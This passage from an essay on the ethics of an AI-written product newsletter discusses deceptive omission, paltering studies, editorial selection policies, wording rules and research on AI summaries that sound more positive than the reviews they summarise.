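Stokke allows that questions are often implicit, so his account can be extended to subscribers who never put theirs to *New for the Home* aloud. One subscriber wants to know what is new. For her, the month's 200 products raise 200 yes-or-no questions, and the 60-word Orrin item answers one of them correctly. It doesn't mislead her, provided she doesn't take the published items for a complete answer. Another subscriber wants to know whether the kettle is good, a question with only two possible answers. The item misleads him because the spout, the guarantee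 and the warm tone all suggest that the kettle is good, while the evidence that it isn't has been left out.

The operator can't know which question each reader has in mind, but can strongly influence it. The heading "Just announced" suggests the question is what is new, while "Worth your money" suggests it is what to buy. On Stokke's account, a heading can turn a true sentence into a false claim. "The spout pours a thin, steady stream" describes the spout when it appears under "Features", but under "What our testers liked" it means that testers liked the stream, which is false because the newsletter has no testers. An operator who puts a "buy" button next to every item will struggle to argue that the only question was what is new.

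### When silence breaches a duty

Fallis (2018), in *Lying and Omissions*, argues that half-truths and other deceptive omissions can be as common, misleading and dangerous as outright lies. He adds that silence may even count as lying where the context makes it a form of communication. Others reserve the word "lie" for statements, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains. That dispute is mostly about a word, whereas the practical difficulty for an operator is that a 60-word item leaves out nearly everything, and most of those omissions are harmless. Lycan also accepts that silence can deceive in some contexts, but he sees a large and principled break somewhere on the scale from lying through concealment to a mere lack of openness.

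An omission breaches a duty most clearly when the missing fact qualifies something the publisher did print. The sticking lid, for example, qualifies the buyers' praise for the spout. If the Orrin is quiet because it heats slowly, a publisher that describes it as "built for quiet mornings" should also say that it takes seven minutes to boil. There is no formula for such cases. Even in US corporate disclosure, where companies have a legal duty to avoid half-truths, *Half-Truths in Corporate Disclosure* (Langevoort, 2025) calls that duty "woefully undertheorized and widely misunderstood".

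Silence can also breach a duty when a publisher has led readers to expect a warning. If *New for the Home* had once told subscribers about a dangerous toaster, or promised them "the good and the bad", they would have reason to assume that a product featured without a warning had nothing wrong with it. The publisher would then have to keep giving warnings or tell readers that it had stopped.

The 140 rejected products are different, since nobody expects a newsletter to report on every mop its software has read about. A better comparison is Kant's example, which Barber discusses, of leaving luggage outside his front door so that the neighbours will think he is going away. Barber says that Kant is trying to deceive them but communicates nothing unless he also looks from the neighbours to the bags with raised eyebrows. Dropping products is like putting out the luggage, because it changes what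 readers can see without telling them anything. It wrongs nobody if the operator only wants a short newsletter, but it is deceptive if the operator wants readers to conclude that new products are mostly good.

Whether an omission is deceptive also depends on how important the missing fact is. A reply on AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, notes that people aren't always entitled to know what they want to know, and that writers aren't always obliged to say they have left something out. A newsletter need not mention an ugly box, but it is much harder to justify not mentioning a lid that sticks on a kettle full of boiling water.

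### "Reviewers call it superb"

A publisher can also quote other people's praise instead of offering its own. "Reviewers call it superb" is true if they did, and the newsletter seems to have given no opinion. Simion (2016), in *Epistemic Norms and 'He Said/She Said' Reporting*, examined a similar practice, political reporting that quotes both sides without assessing either. In 2009, the US politician Sarah Palin wrote that Barack Obama's health reforms would make sick people stand before a "death panel". The proposals included nothing of the kind, but more than 60 per cent of mainstream US news outlets simply quoted her and her opponents. In a poll a month later, 30 per cent of respondents believed the claim, and belief was more common among those who said they were following the debate very closely. The poll can't show that this kind of reporting caused the error, but it evidently didn't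 prevent it.

Simion argues that such reports also imply that the quotations are relevant to whether the claim is true, and that they are all the reporter can say in the time available. She thinks reporters need justification for what they imply as well as for what they state. A reporter who could have checked the claim but didn't had no justification for implying that there was nothing more to say. And if the people quoted had a lot to gain by lying, their words may not be relevant to whether the claim is true. Simion makes an exception for emergencies. If the only two bridge experts in town disagree about whether a busy bridge is about to collapse, the reporter should broadcast the warning at once, even if neither expert is very reliable.

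There is no emergency about a kettle. Buyers have no obvious reason to lie about a spout, so their praise is relevant, but it isn't all that the newsletter could have said, because its software had also read the nine complaints. Praise from the maker does worse, since the maker profits if readers believe it. (The 58 decibels are a partial exception, because anyone with a sound meter could check them.)

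Elizabeth Fricker, another philosopher, has objected that hearers often can't be sure what a speaker implied, which makes it hard to hold the speaker responsible. Simion answers that readers of news don't have to guess, because news exists to give them the available information on matters that concern them. Her answer applies to a product feed only as far as the feed looks like news, as *New for the Home* does. She also sets matters of taste aside, so her argument applies little to "superb" but a good deal to "the lid shuts firmly". Unlike readers of one-sided praise, readers of the reports she criticises at least knew that there was a dispute, because the reports quoted both sides.

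### How palterers and their targets judge the same words

Paltering is the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied it in negotiations through two pilot studies and six experiments. They distinguish it from lying, which uses false statements, and from lying by omission, which means passively failing to disclose something relevant.

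In one experiment, 80 students each played the seller of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth much more for commercial development, which the buyer planned. When the seller asked about the plans, the buyer told the truth, lied, or paltered with a reply that began "We have only ever developed residential property before." Sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept. Afterwards they learned the buyer's real plans and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

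| What the buyer did | Sellers who expected commercial use | Average lowest price | Honesty rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Paltered | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lied | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

Paltering, or misleading with true statements, deceived the sellers about as well as lying did and damaged the buyer's reputation about as much when the truth came out. The differences were not statistically significant.

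People who palter judge it less harshly than the people they mislead. In another experiment, 258 people imagined buying or selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When asked about engine problems, the seller said only that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather the week before. Participants in the seller's role rated the seller's ethics at 3.42 out of 7 on average, while those in the buyer's role, who learned what the seller had left out, rated them at 2.49. The gap was wider in a live online negotiation, where researchers told buyers to palter. Those buyers rated their own honesty at 5.0, but the sellers they dealt with rated it at 2.8.

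Paltering is also more tempting than lying. Rogers and colleagues offered 550 people a choice between admitting a car's faults and misleading the buyer. When misleading meant a lie with an 80 per cent chance of a sale, 55 per cent chose it, compared with 71 per cent when it meant a palter with only a 60 per cent chance. An operator's comfort with the Orrin item is therefore not good evidence that readers would be comfortable with it too.

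No subscriber asked about the lid, but that is a weak defence because readers of an automated feed often have nobody to ask. In a further experiment with 255 people, participants who imagined paltering in reply to a direct question judged themselves more harshly than those who imagined doing it unprompted (2.74 against 3.41). But buyers protect themselves by asking questions. Rogers and colleagues mention an earlier study in which buyers of a computer with a faulty hard drive never heard about the fault unless they asked direct questions.

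Other researchers have accused Francesca Gino, a co-author of *Artful Paltering*, of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a page about who collected the data, three of her four co-authors report that she was involved in data collection for the second pilot study but not for any of the others. The fourth, Richard Zeckhauser, answers "don't know" for every study. The second pilot surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52 per cent said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations and 21 per cent said they lied. Those two figures need the most caution, but the experiments described above do not depend on them.

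All the experiments concerned negotiations, and the researchers always revealed the truth to the people they had misled. Most subscribers will never learn how a feed chose its items, so the operator may keep their trust for much longer than the palterers in the experiments did.

### Four defences

Every publisher selects, and selection is not in itself deceptive. But the title *New for the Home* suggests one kind of selection, and the software carries out another. Boasting about the selection could mislead readers more. Rogers and colleagues describe a recruiter who has only one suitable candidate and tells her, truthfully, that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten strongest. Similarly, "We go through 200 products a month to bring you 60" would be true but would suggest a search for quality that never took place.

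Praise can harm the buyer, who is out $49, and the maker of a better kettle, who lost the sale. Fehige and Wessels add, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, that people want not to have false beliefs, apart from the consequences, so a false belief can be part of a harm as well as a cause of it. With kettles this harm is minor, and most people would mind the wasted money more. But it would explain why a subscriber who never bought anything might still feel cheated on learning how the feed worked.

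Concern for small makers is a better defence. Nine complaints from 70 buyers may come from one bad batch, and a warning in a popular newsletter could ruin a small firm. People often make similar allowances in private life. In Adler's example, a friend asks Mark where Laura is just after the couple have separated, and Mark truthfully says that she is away on business. Adler thinks this kind of tact is better than a lie. Barber replies that the answer was honest if the friend only wanted to know where Laura was, but a dishonest hint if he was really asking whether everything was all right. Unlike the friend, the subscriber may be about to spend money because of what she is told, and she would bear the cost of the newsletter's kindness to the maker. The newsletter could protect the maker by leaving the kettle out instead of calling its guarantee "reassuring".

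The last defence is that software intends nothing, but the people who set it up do have intentions. If deception has to be intentional, as Carson holds, a language model that condenses product pages may not be deceiving anyone. Barber's broader category of dishonesty, which covers hints as well as lies, also requires a speaker who knows that what he expresses is untrue. But somebody wrote the rule that drops products with unfavourable texts, somebody asked for 60 lively words, and somebody may have tied a manager's bonus to clicks or sales. If any of them knew that readers would take the items for tested recommendations, and wanted that, that person is deceiving readers by means of the software. Much the same happened in the land negotiation, where the sellers marked down the buyers for words that the researchers had trained the buyers to say.

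Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody wanted the false impression. The person who wrote the rule may have just wanted a pleasant newsletter, and the person who wrote the prompt may have wanted short items. In Simion's account of indirect blame, a person can be to blame for a result because they are to blame for something that led to it. In her bridge example, the reporter may have only two poor sources because he was too lazy to find better ones, or because a cheap owner refused to pay for a second reporter. Broadcasting the warning is still right, but the reporter or the owner is to blame for the poor sourcing. Simion was writing about newsrooms, but an operator who never pays anyone to compare the items with their sources is very like the cheap owner.

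Negligence is therefore enough to make an operator responsible, although it isn't enough to make the operator a deceiver. A careless operator owes readers a correction and a better process, but has not lied to them. How much blame is fair depends on how easily the operator could have foreseen the mistake and prevented it. At *New for the Home*, somebody could have found the missing lid complaints in a few minutes by reading the Orrin item next to its sources. Responsibility should also follow control. A freelancer who wrote the prompt and never saw the rejected products has less to answer for than an owner who set the rule, the prompt and the bonuses. (The law can likewise hold a publisher liable without intent, as a later section explains.)

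Ignorance also does not excuse an operator for long. When the first subscriber writes in to ask who tested the kettle, the operator learns that the items imply someone did. If the operator changes nothing after that, it is knowingly giving a false impression.

### Would readers object if they saw the rule?

The reply on AskPhilosophers suggests a practical test. It discusses an employee who is careful to say nothing false but hopes his boss will assume he has done his job properly. According to the reply, this is wrong because he is manipulating her in a way she would probably object to if she found out.

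An operator can apply the same idea to a feed by imagining that a subscriber is given the selection rule, the list of 140 rejected products and everything the software read about the Orrin. The feed has misled her if she would say "You knew about the lid" or "I thought you had tried these", but not if she would only say that she would have liked more lamps. The answer may depend on the feed's title. A subscriber to *Good News from Kettle Makers* probably wouldn't be surprised by the rule, though she might still want to know about the lid.

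The test does not depend on anyone's intentions, so it works for software. But operators shouldn't answer it themselves, since people who imagined paltering about the car rated the seller's ethics almost a full point higher than people who imagined being the buyer. It is better to show the material to a few real subscribers. Their objections won't always be decisive, because a newsletter may have good reason to withhold something, such as a complaint that turned out to be about a different kettle. The operator should then be able to give that reason to the subscriber who objected.

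## Choosing what to publish: editorial policy for the selection rule

If subscribers would object to how *New for the Home* picks its items, the operator can change the selection rule, tell readers about it, or do both. This gives four basic policies, all starting from the same 200 products a month. The figures below come from the typical month described earlier, in which 80 of the 200 products are good. The software rates 60 products as favourable, of which 40 are good and 20 are poor.

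| Policy | What readers may rightly infer | Main cost | Who it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything examined, with a verdict | The publisher's opinion of each product | Evidence for 200 verdicts | Publishers with testers, or with few products |
| List everything, without a verdict | The product exists and is new | A long list that doesn't help anyone choose | Trade listings and databases |
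| Publish approved products only, as a declared guide | The publisher approves of each product, on the grounds it gives | Real grounds for each approval | Critics and specialists |
| Publish favourable items only, without saying so | Somebody wrote well of the product | Readers' false beliefs | Feeds on which nobody spends money |

### Four policies for the same 200 products

Publishing a verdict on every product examined tells readers the most. They can even conclude that nobody examined a kettle that is missing. But if *New for the Home* printed its software's ratings as verdicts, it would mark down 140 products, 40 of which are good. The makers of those 40, who now lose only some free publicity, would face undeserved public criticism. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, tells staff to "make a real effort to obtain a response" from anyone they portray in a negative light (*The Associated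 Press Statement of News Values and Principles*, 2024). Here that could mean writing to 140 makers a month. The honest verdict on many products would be "not enough evidence".

A publisher that can't print 200 verdicts could print the most surprising ones. Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *What is Newsworthy?*, reject completely unselective reporting as a standard of fairness, since nobody wants a weather report that covers every sunny day in Los Angeles. In their model, an outlet reports a result only if a reader who missed it would lose more by acting on her old beliefs than the report costs her in time. How newsworthy a result is then depends on how far it lies from what she expected. Their measure, the continuous ranked probability score, is simple to compute for star ratings from 1 to 5:

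score = Σ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ result])², for x = 1 to 4

F(x) is the probability readers gave to a rating of x or lower, and the second term is 1 if the actual rating was x or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose readers expect 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 per cent of products to earn one, two, three, four and five stars respectively. A five-star product then scores 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.40, a one-star product scores the same, and a three-star product scores 0.20. Under a fair rule, the publisher would print five-star and one-star results equally often and leave out three-star results.

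Now suppose that years of cheerful newsletters have led readers to expect 5, 5, 20, 40 and 30 per cent. A five-star product now scores 0.59 and a one-star product 2.29. The more favourable readers' expectations are, the more they need to hear about bad products, which *New for the Home* leaves out.

A lopsided feed can still be fair, though. Armona and colleagues examined US network television news from 1968 to 2013. Bad unemployment figures seemed to get far more coverage than good ones, but much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how surprising each figure was.

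Listing everything without a verdict is more modest. Readers learn that the Orrin kettle exists, how much it holds and what it costs. Even a bare listing conveys something, because including an item as news presents it as important enough to deserve attention, and a prominent position presents it as more important still (Siegel, 2021, *Salience principles for democracy*). If the operator puts the Orrin first with a large photograph, they are selecting again. Alphabetical order avoids this. The list suits a shop buyer who wants to know what is available, but it won't tell a subscriber about the kettle's lid.

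Readers of a declared guide know what inclusion means, but they can't conclude much about a missing product, which the publisher may have rejected or never seen. If *New for the Home* renamed its feed "Our 60 picks" without changing its contents, it would be honest about the selection but would make the underlying problem worse, because a third of the picks would be poor and the implied recommendation would become explicit. The publisher needs grounds for approving products before it renames the feed.

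Publishing only favourable items without saying so is the easiest policy, but readers can rightly infer so little from it that few would subscribe for that information. The policy does little harm in a sheet of cheerful village notices, but it is hard to defend when the items appear next to a "buy" button.

### The argument over BuzzFeed Books

Editors argued about positive-only publishing long before language models wrote product items. In November 2013, Isaac Fitzgerald, BuzzFeed's new books editor, told the journalism institute Poynter that his section wouldn't run negative reviews. "Why waste breath talking smack about something?" he asked in the interview, which Gawker quoted. He said that people in the online books community respected how hard authors work. He called his principle the Bambi Rule, after the film: "If you can't say something nice, don't say nothing at all."

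He still defended it two years later, telling Taeckens (2015) in *Reviewers & Critics* that he wanted to be the friend who grabs your sleeve and tells you what to read next. Between 30 and 50 books arrived every day, and staff covered the ones they found interesting. This is a good argument about how to use scarce space. Most of those books would get no mention, so a bad review of an obscure novel warns people off something they would never have bought, and takes the place of a review of a book they might have loved.

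In Nieman Reports' *Select, Shape, Celebrate*, Maria Popova, founder of the website Brain Pickings, describes a kind of criticism that works as "a celebration of the good by systematic omission of the bad". Readers who follow one writer's recommendations for long enough learn what she considers good, and so what she would leave out. Popova says she writes recommendations based on her own taste, and doesn't call them reviews.

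Critics replied quickly. Tom Scocca of Gawker noted that Fitzgerald had been a publisher's director of publicity, and added drily that BuzzFeed would now also be "a good friend to books". The Dish's *Burying The Hatchet Job* (2013) collected other replies. Scott Lemieux called a blanket ban "of service to nothing but advertising revenues" and cited a review from which potential buyers could learn that a book on fracking was badly written and skipped many of the issues. Paul Constant thought the boom in self-publishing made negative reviews more necessary than ever. Maria Bustillos answered Fitzgerald's point about respect by arguing that critics respect an author by reading closely and publishing whatever they find.

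The American Conservative pointed out that a publication wanting only positive reviews must either suppress the negative ones it receives or guess whether a book is good before anyone has read it.

*BuzzFeed's all-positive books section* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2013), by Ann Friedman, came closest to settling the matter. Friedman, who disclosed that Fitzgerald was a friend, thought the pledge made no sense for a publication that offers critics' views of new books, but more sense for one that wants to build a community of readers and writers. Fitzgerald told her that his section was "recommended reading".

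That defence works for BuzzFeed Books because somebody there had read the book and liked it, and because the section was open about what it was doing. *New for the Home* can't use it because nobody there has boiled water in the Orrin, and a feed with no taste of its own can't teach readers a standard in the way Popova describes. Fitzgerald admitted that blurbs, early reviews and relationships with publicists influenced his choices, but said the quality of the book mattered most. *New for the Home* often has only the equivalent of the blurb to go on. Its software also takes the worse option in The American Conservative's dilemma, since it reads the complaints before dropping the product.

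### Positive-only by accident

Fitzgerald made a decision, but reviewing can drift in the same direction without one. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Article Claiming Music Criticism Lost Its Edge, With a Twist*, more than four out of five albums released in 2018 averaged at least 70 out of 100 on the review site Metacritic. Those albums may have been good, but an automated feed can drift for purely mechanical reasons. Its operator can find those reasons by logging every product, including those the software dropped.

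Here are five rows from such a log. The rating is the software's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how favourable the source texts are. The rule requires a rating of at least 0.70 and a working shop link.

| Product | Source texts | Rating | Link | Outcome | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorrel lamp | Maker only | 0.93 | Yes | Published | 1 |
| Orrin kettle | Maker, 70 buyers | 0.86 | Yes | Published | 3 |
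| Tamsin fan | Maker, 25 buyers | 0.71 | Yes | Published | 58 |
| Pell mop | Maker, 12 buyers | 0.81 | No | Dropped: no link | – |
| Halden kettle | One magazine test | 0.52 | Yes | Dropped: rating | – |

The feed included the Sorrel lamp on the basis of its maker's claims. Makers announce launches but rarely mention defects such as sticking lids, so a feed that starts from press releases is positive before it applies any rule. AP staff may never publish a news release in its original form. AP's *Telling the Story* requires them to judge whether it is credible, add information from other sources and credit the release. In the log, this filter appears as a "source texts" column full of "maker only" entries. Its worst effect is not visible there, because a product whose maker sent out nothing has no row. To find those products, the operator has to compare the log with an outside list, such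 as a large shop's new arrivals.

Buyers' reviews can be slanted too, even if every one is honest. Calandrino's research proposal, *Beyond Fake Reviews*, includes the examples of a business that asks for reviews soon after purchase, before long-term faults appear, and one that urges dissatisfied buyers to contact it directly. Either practice may be good customer service. If the log also recorded review dates, the first would appear as a cluster of reviews in the week of delivery.

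The link requirement excluded the Pell mop. Under Amazon's *Associates Program Policies*, a website earns its standard commission when a reader clicks through a special link and orders something within a limited time. An item that persuades people not to buy earns nothing, and neither does an item about a product that is no longer on sale. Shops withdraw some products because they are faulty, and a template that requires a working link then removes those products from the newsletter too, even though the requirement looks like a technical convenience. The operator can detect this by checking whether, among products with similar ratings, the ones without links disappear. Affiliate marketing is common. Glide Publishing Platform reported in 2024 that researchers in Leipzig and Weimar ran 7,392 product-review searches and found that most of the high-ranking reviews used it.

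The filter's threshold of 0.70 rejected the Halden kettle. The filter can reject both a furious complaint and a sober laboratory report, and the log records only a number as the reason for each of its many rejections.

Nobody rejected the Tamsin fan, but it is item 58 in the feed, and few subscribers will scroll that far. If the software orders items by clicks, counting published products won't reveal any filter, so the operator has to compare positions with ratings. The effect of the ordering depends on which clicks the software counts, so the log should record them. Friedman observed that takedowns are good at attracting traffic, so ranking by clicks on headlines might push harsh items up in a feed that had any. Ranking by clicks on the "buy" button would more plausibly do the reverse.

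### Filtering on tone and filtering on evidence

A magazine tested the Halden kettle by boiling it 500 times. The lid and seal held, it boiled in three and a half minutes, and the reviewer called it "adequate". The Sorrel lamp's maker called the lamp "a radiant new companion for your evenings". The rule dropped the kettle and put the lamp at the top. Both decisions might change if someone swapped the dull and glowing adjectives but kept every fact. If they did, the rule would be filtering on tone, because a rule that filters on evidence of quality changes its decision only when the facts change.

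Only the second kind of rule supports a recommendation, because a buyer needs to know how the kettle performs. Tone gives some evidence of this, since buyers tend to write more warmly about things that work, which is largely why the present rule does better than chance. But makers write warmly about everything, so a rule that mixes text from buyers and makers gives weight to text that would have been the same for a bad product.

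An evidence rule bases selection on who used the product, how many people used it, for how long, and what went wrong. Nine of 70 Orrin buyers, or 13 per cent, complained about the lid. Allowing for chance, a 95 per cent interval puts the true rate among buyers like these between about 7 and 23 per cent, so a limit of 5 per cent would exclude the kettle even at the low end of that range. People who write reviews may not be typical buyers, and the interval can't correct for that. AP's data standards require staff to consider the method, sample size and date, and to avoid percentage comparisons from a small base. For example, two complaints from 12 buyers is a higher rate, 17 per cent, but much weaker evidence than the Orrin figure.

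But most new products have no such evidence in the month they go on sale. *New for the Home* could combine two of the policies by listing all 200 products in a line each when they appear, then recommending a few of them months later, once people have used them. Its recommendations would be fewer and later, and would probably earn less commission. This is still the best choice for a newsletter that can't test anything itself.

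### What AP and others do

AP keeps its commercial activities separate from its newsroom, and its staff must return test items of more than nominal value, such as electronics. Staff must also check automatically produced content thoroughly, be transparent about it and identify the data sources. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), journalists may use AI for tasks such as translation, headlines and summaries, but it can't replace editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces. Barrett, in *Standards around generative AI*, had earlier described the journalist's central role at AP as "gathering, evaluating and ordering facts", all of which *New for the Home* has handed to software.

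A team at the advertising company Taboola, separate from AP's newsroom, made the content for AP's shopping site, AP Buyline. Axios' *AP launches e-commerce site with Taboola* (2024) described the site as part of an effort to earn more from consumers. AP Buyline told readers that it earned commission on purchases and that its writers tested products directly "whenever feasible". By autumn 2024, a notice on its shopping pages said that AP staff supervised and edited the content.

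Separation protects reporters from commercial pressure, but it does less for a shopper who sees "AP" above a list of mattresses. "Whenever feasible" is also too loose to copy, because she can't tell from it whether anyone tried a particular mattress. A better policy would make that clear for each item.

An operator should be careful about borrowing rules from a newsroom that is funded differently. A broadcaster that earns no commission, for example, has less need for a rule about shop links. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian, and finds that each uses AI in keeping with its funding and editorial values. The Society of Professional Journalists may soon offer small publishers a more suitable model. It is revising its voluntary ethics code for the first time in 12 years, mainly because of AI, and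 wants the code to guide independent creators as well (Noveck, 2026, *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*).

### A policy that fits on one page

For *New for the Home*, a written policy might read:

> We list every new household product under $200 that we find on general sale in the US. We do not cover food, medicines or baby goods. We recommend a product only after an independent test, or after 50 buyers have reported on at least three months' use and no more than 5 per cent of them describe the same fault. Favourable wording never counts. Each recommendation names the most serious fault we know of, and we never recommend a product with an unresolved safety fault. We keep a record of every product we examine, with its sources, our decision, the reason and the version of the rule. Each month an editor reads the records of 20 rejected products chosen at random. The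 software that selects products has no access to links, commissions or the names of advertisers, and we return samples. We check every recommended product against recall notices each day, and against new buyers' reports after six and 12 months, and we tell readers what we find.

The exact numbers matter less than having some, because "well reviewed" can mean anything on a slow day. Scope matters more than it seems to. GroundUp's *Omitting to publish can violate your readers’ right to be informed*, by the South African news site's editors, compares their own national coverage with that of the Limpopo Mirror, a small community paper. The Mirror has no duty to report events outside its area, because its readers understand what area it covers. In the same way, nobody can fairly complain that *New for the Home* missed a faulty pram if subscribers know that it doesn't cover baby goods. The operator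 therefore has to publish the first clause where they will see it. (How to word such notices is a separate problem, and so are the legal rules on suppressing customers' reviews.)

An operator is more likely to skip the fourth clause than any other, because rejected items earn no money. Without it there is no log, and no one can see any of the accidental filters described above. The fifth clause works only if someone removes the link column from the data the software reads, because an instruction to ignore the column isn't enough.

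### When a published product turns out badly

GroundUp's editors accept that every publication has to leave things out, but they consider it a clear violation of readers' rights to start covering a story and not finish it. Their example is a newspaper that reports a trial but never the verdict. They admit that this happens to them, because reporters change jobs and stories get overlooked. At the present rate, a product feed starts 720 stories a year, about 240 of them about poor products. Its operator has less of an excuse for leaving stories unfinished, because automated coverage doesn't depend on a reporter staying in the job.

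A recall is the urgent case. Within a day, the operator should put a warning at the top of the web page, remove the "buy" link and email everyone who received the original item, since editing the page won't change the copy in a subscriber's inbox. Similarly, when AP corrects an earlier day's error, it asks news organisations that used the wrong information to carry the correction. The old item should stay online beneath the warning, because someone who bought the product and comes back to check may assume that all is well if the item has been deleted.

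If a product merely proves disappointing, the right response depends on what the publisher knew when the item came out. Suppose the Orrin's seal perishes after a year. Nobody could have known that at launch, so a dated update is enough. But the complaints about the lid were already in the source texts. The operator left out information that it had and readers needed, even though no sentence in the item is false. AP requires staff to label the correction of a factual error as a correction and forbids softer words such as "clarifies" or "minor edits". *New for the Home* should apply the same standard to the lid and say that it had the complaints and omitted them. If Orrin later redesigns the lid, the page should record the change and its date so that readers can tell which version of the kettle they own.

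## Writing each item without suggesting more quality than the evidence shows

A newsletter can choose its products well and still describe them too favorably. Even if a laboratory had tested and approved the Orrin kettle, "built for quiet mornings" would be a claim the laboratory had not checked. *New for the Home* therefore needs wording rules whichever selection policy it adopts.

### How wording praises without making a claim

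Evaluative adjectives are the easiest device to spot. Calling the Orrin's two-year guarantee "reassuring" adds no facts about it, but suggests that somebody compared guarantees and liked this one. An editor can test an adjective by asking what evidence would make it false. Measuring the capacity could disprove "1.2-litre", but nothing could disprove "reassuring". Some adjectives both describe and evaluate, such as "slim" for a spout that someone who disliked it would call "narrow".

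Writers also turn features into benefits. Saying that a kettle's five temperature settings "cover everything from green tea to coffee" claims a benefit that depends on the settings being accurate, which nobody checked. Describing its noise as "about as loud as conversation" flatters the kettle, even though the comparison seems only to explain an unfamiliar unit. A person choosing a kettle needs to know how loud other kettles are.

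Descriptions that repeat buyers' praise usually leave out how many buyers gave it. "Buyers praise the slim spout" would be true if two of the 70 had done so. If 14 had, that would be a fair number, but a reader would hardly guess from "buyers" that the other 56 hadn't.

Reviewers' recommendations are weaker evidence than they sound. The Lazaridis Institute explains that in the reviews Packard and Berger analysed, people who had bought little from the site were almost four times as likely to write "I recommend" as people who had bought a lot. Novices tend to assume that everybody shares their tastes, while people who know a subject describe what they enjoyed. In the final experiment, novices more often chose the worse of two products and then recommended it, and people who saw those endorsements were more likely to choose the worse product than people who saw none. An item should therefore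 report what buyers noticed about the product and leave out whether they recommend it.

A description can also present a fault as a matter of preference. The seven-minute boil might appear as "best for patient users", and a check for missing facts might well pass it, because the phrase hints at the slowness. A trait is a matter of preference only if someone would choose it. Nobody wants a slow kettle or a lid that sticks, but some people want a small kettle, so "suits one or two people" is useful advice about a 1.2-litre one.

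The order of the points in an item, and the space each one gets, affect how readers judge the whole item. If a problem with the lid gets half a sentence after four sentences of praise, readers will reasonably assume it is minor. A photograph, a headline and a "buy" button add to the space that praise takes up, even when the text is balanced.

### The Orrin item, rewritten

Here is a version without these devices:

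> Orrin's new steel kettle holds 1.2 litres and has five temperature settings. Orrin rates its noise at 58 decibels, and according to the manual a full kettle takes seven minutes to boil. Of 70 buyers who posted reviews, nine said the lid sticks and 14 praised the spout. The kettle has a two-year guarantee and costs $49.

| Original | Rewrite | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| "The new Orrin kettle is built for quiet mornings." | Capacity and settings | A promised benefit, and the hint that somebody found the kettle quiet |
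| "58 decibels, about as loud as conversation" | "58 decibels", credited to Orrin | A flattering comparison |
| "cover everything from green tea to coffee" | Nothing | The hint that somebody made those drinks |
| No boiling time | Seven minutes, from the manual | The half-truth about a quiet kettle |
| "Buyers praise the slim spout and its thin, steady stream." | Nine complaints and 14 compliments, out of 70 | The impression that buyers in general approve |
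| "a reassuring two-year guarantee" | "a two-year guarantee" | An opinion about the guarantee |
| "comes in four colours" | Nothing | Space that a fault could use |

The original has 62 words and the rewrite has 56, so lack of room was never a good reason to omit the lid. The rewrite mentions the lid before the spout, although more buyers mentioned the spout, because the lid is a safety matter. Giving the total of 70 is fair to Orrin, since "buyers complain about the lid" would exaggerate in the other direction. ("Of 70 buyers whose reviews we read" would be wrong, because only software read them.)

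The new version is duller, and an operator may worry about losing readers. A field experiment on the travel site Trip.com offers some reassurance. Wang, Tong and Dong (2025), in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews*, found that AI summaries raised hotel purchases and that customers preferred summaries that were objective, concise and easy to read. Customers also read fewer detailed reviews once they had a summary, so they are less likely to find out about a fault that the summary omits.

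### Do AI summaries sound warmer than their sources?

The operator of *New for the Home* asked for lively wording and got it. An operator who asks for plain wording may still get praise if language models make text more positive when they summarize it. Quan and Shen (2026) argue in *Soft Deception by Design* that models do this. They collected TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 hotels in 21 large US cities, along with 96,630 gu reviews from the preceding 12 months, and scored the sentiment of both on a scale from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings and for hotels with few reviews.

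Quan and Shen suggest that training for helpfulness and safety gives models a tendency to write positively, and that models rely on it when reviews contain little information. If they are right, a feed of new products is especially prone to this bias, since new products have few reviews.

But the scores come from VADER, a program that looks up emotional words in a dictionary, adds up their values with some adjustments, and squeezes the raw sum x into the range from −1 to +1:

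score = x / √(x² + 15)

A sum of 4 gives a VADER score of 4/√31, or 0.72, and a sum of 11 gives 11/√136, or 0.94. These are almost exactly the averages that Quan and Shen found. Suppose a mild word of praise is worth about 2 points. A guest who calls the room clean and the staff friendly reaches 4, while a summary that covers five or six aspects of the hotel in equally mild words reaches about 11. The summary scores higher because it praises more aspects, even though its wording is no warmer than the guest's. The real summaries may also be warmer, but VADER scores can't distinguish warmer praise from more praise.

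The scale also stops at 1.00, so when guests' reviews average 0.90, a summary can score at most 0.10 higher. This keeps the gap small for the best-liked hotels whatever the model does, and probably explains some of the difference in the gap between good and bad hotels.

Quan and Shen list VADER among their study's limitations. David Holtz of Columbia Business School, who discussed the study at an FTC conference and discloses part-time paid work at OpenAI, called the result striking. But in *Generative AI as a market intermediary* (Holtz, 2026) he asked whether it would survive other measures of sentiment, and he thought one website and one summariser too narrow a basis for a claim about AI in general. He wanted to see other models and other prompts. (He also discussed a car-sales experiment with positive-only summaries, which the next section describes.)

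### When the summary changes the verdict

A measure that only counts changes of verdict is less sensitive to density. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change fraction is the share of pairs in which the labels differ:

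φ = (1/n) Σ 1[source label ≠ summary label]

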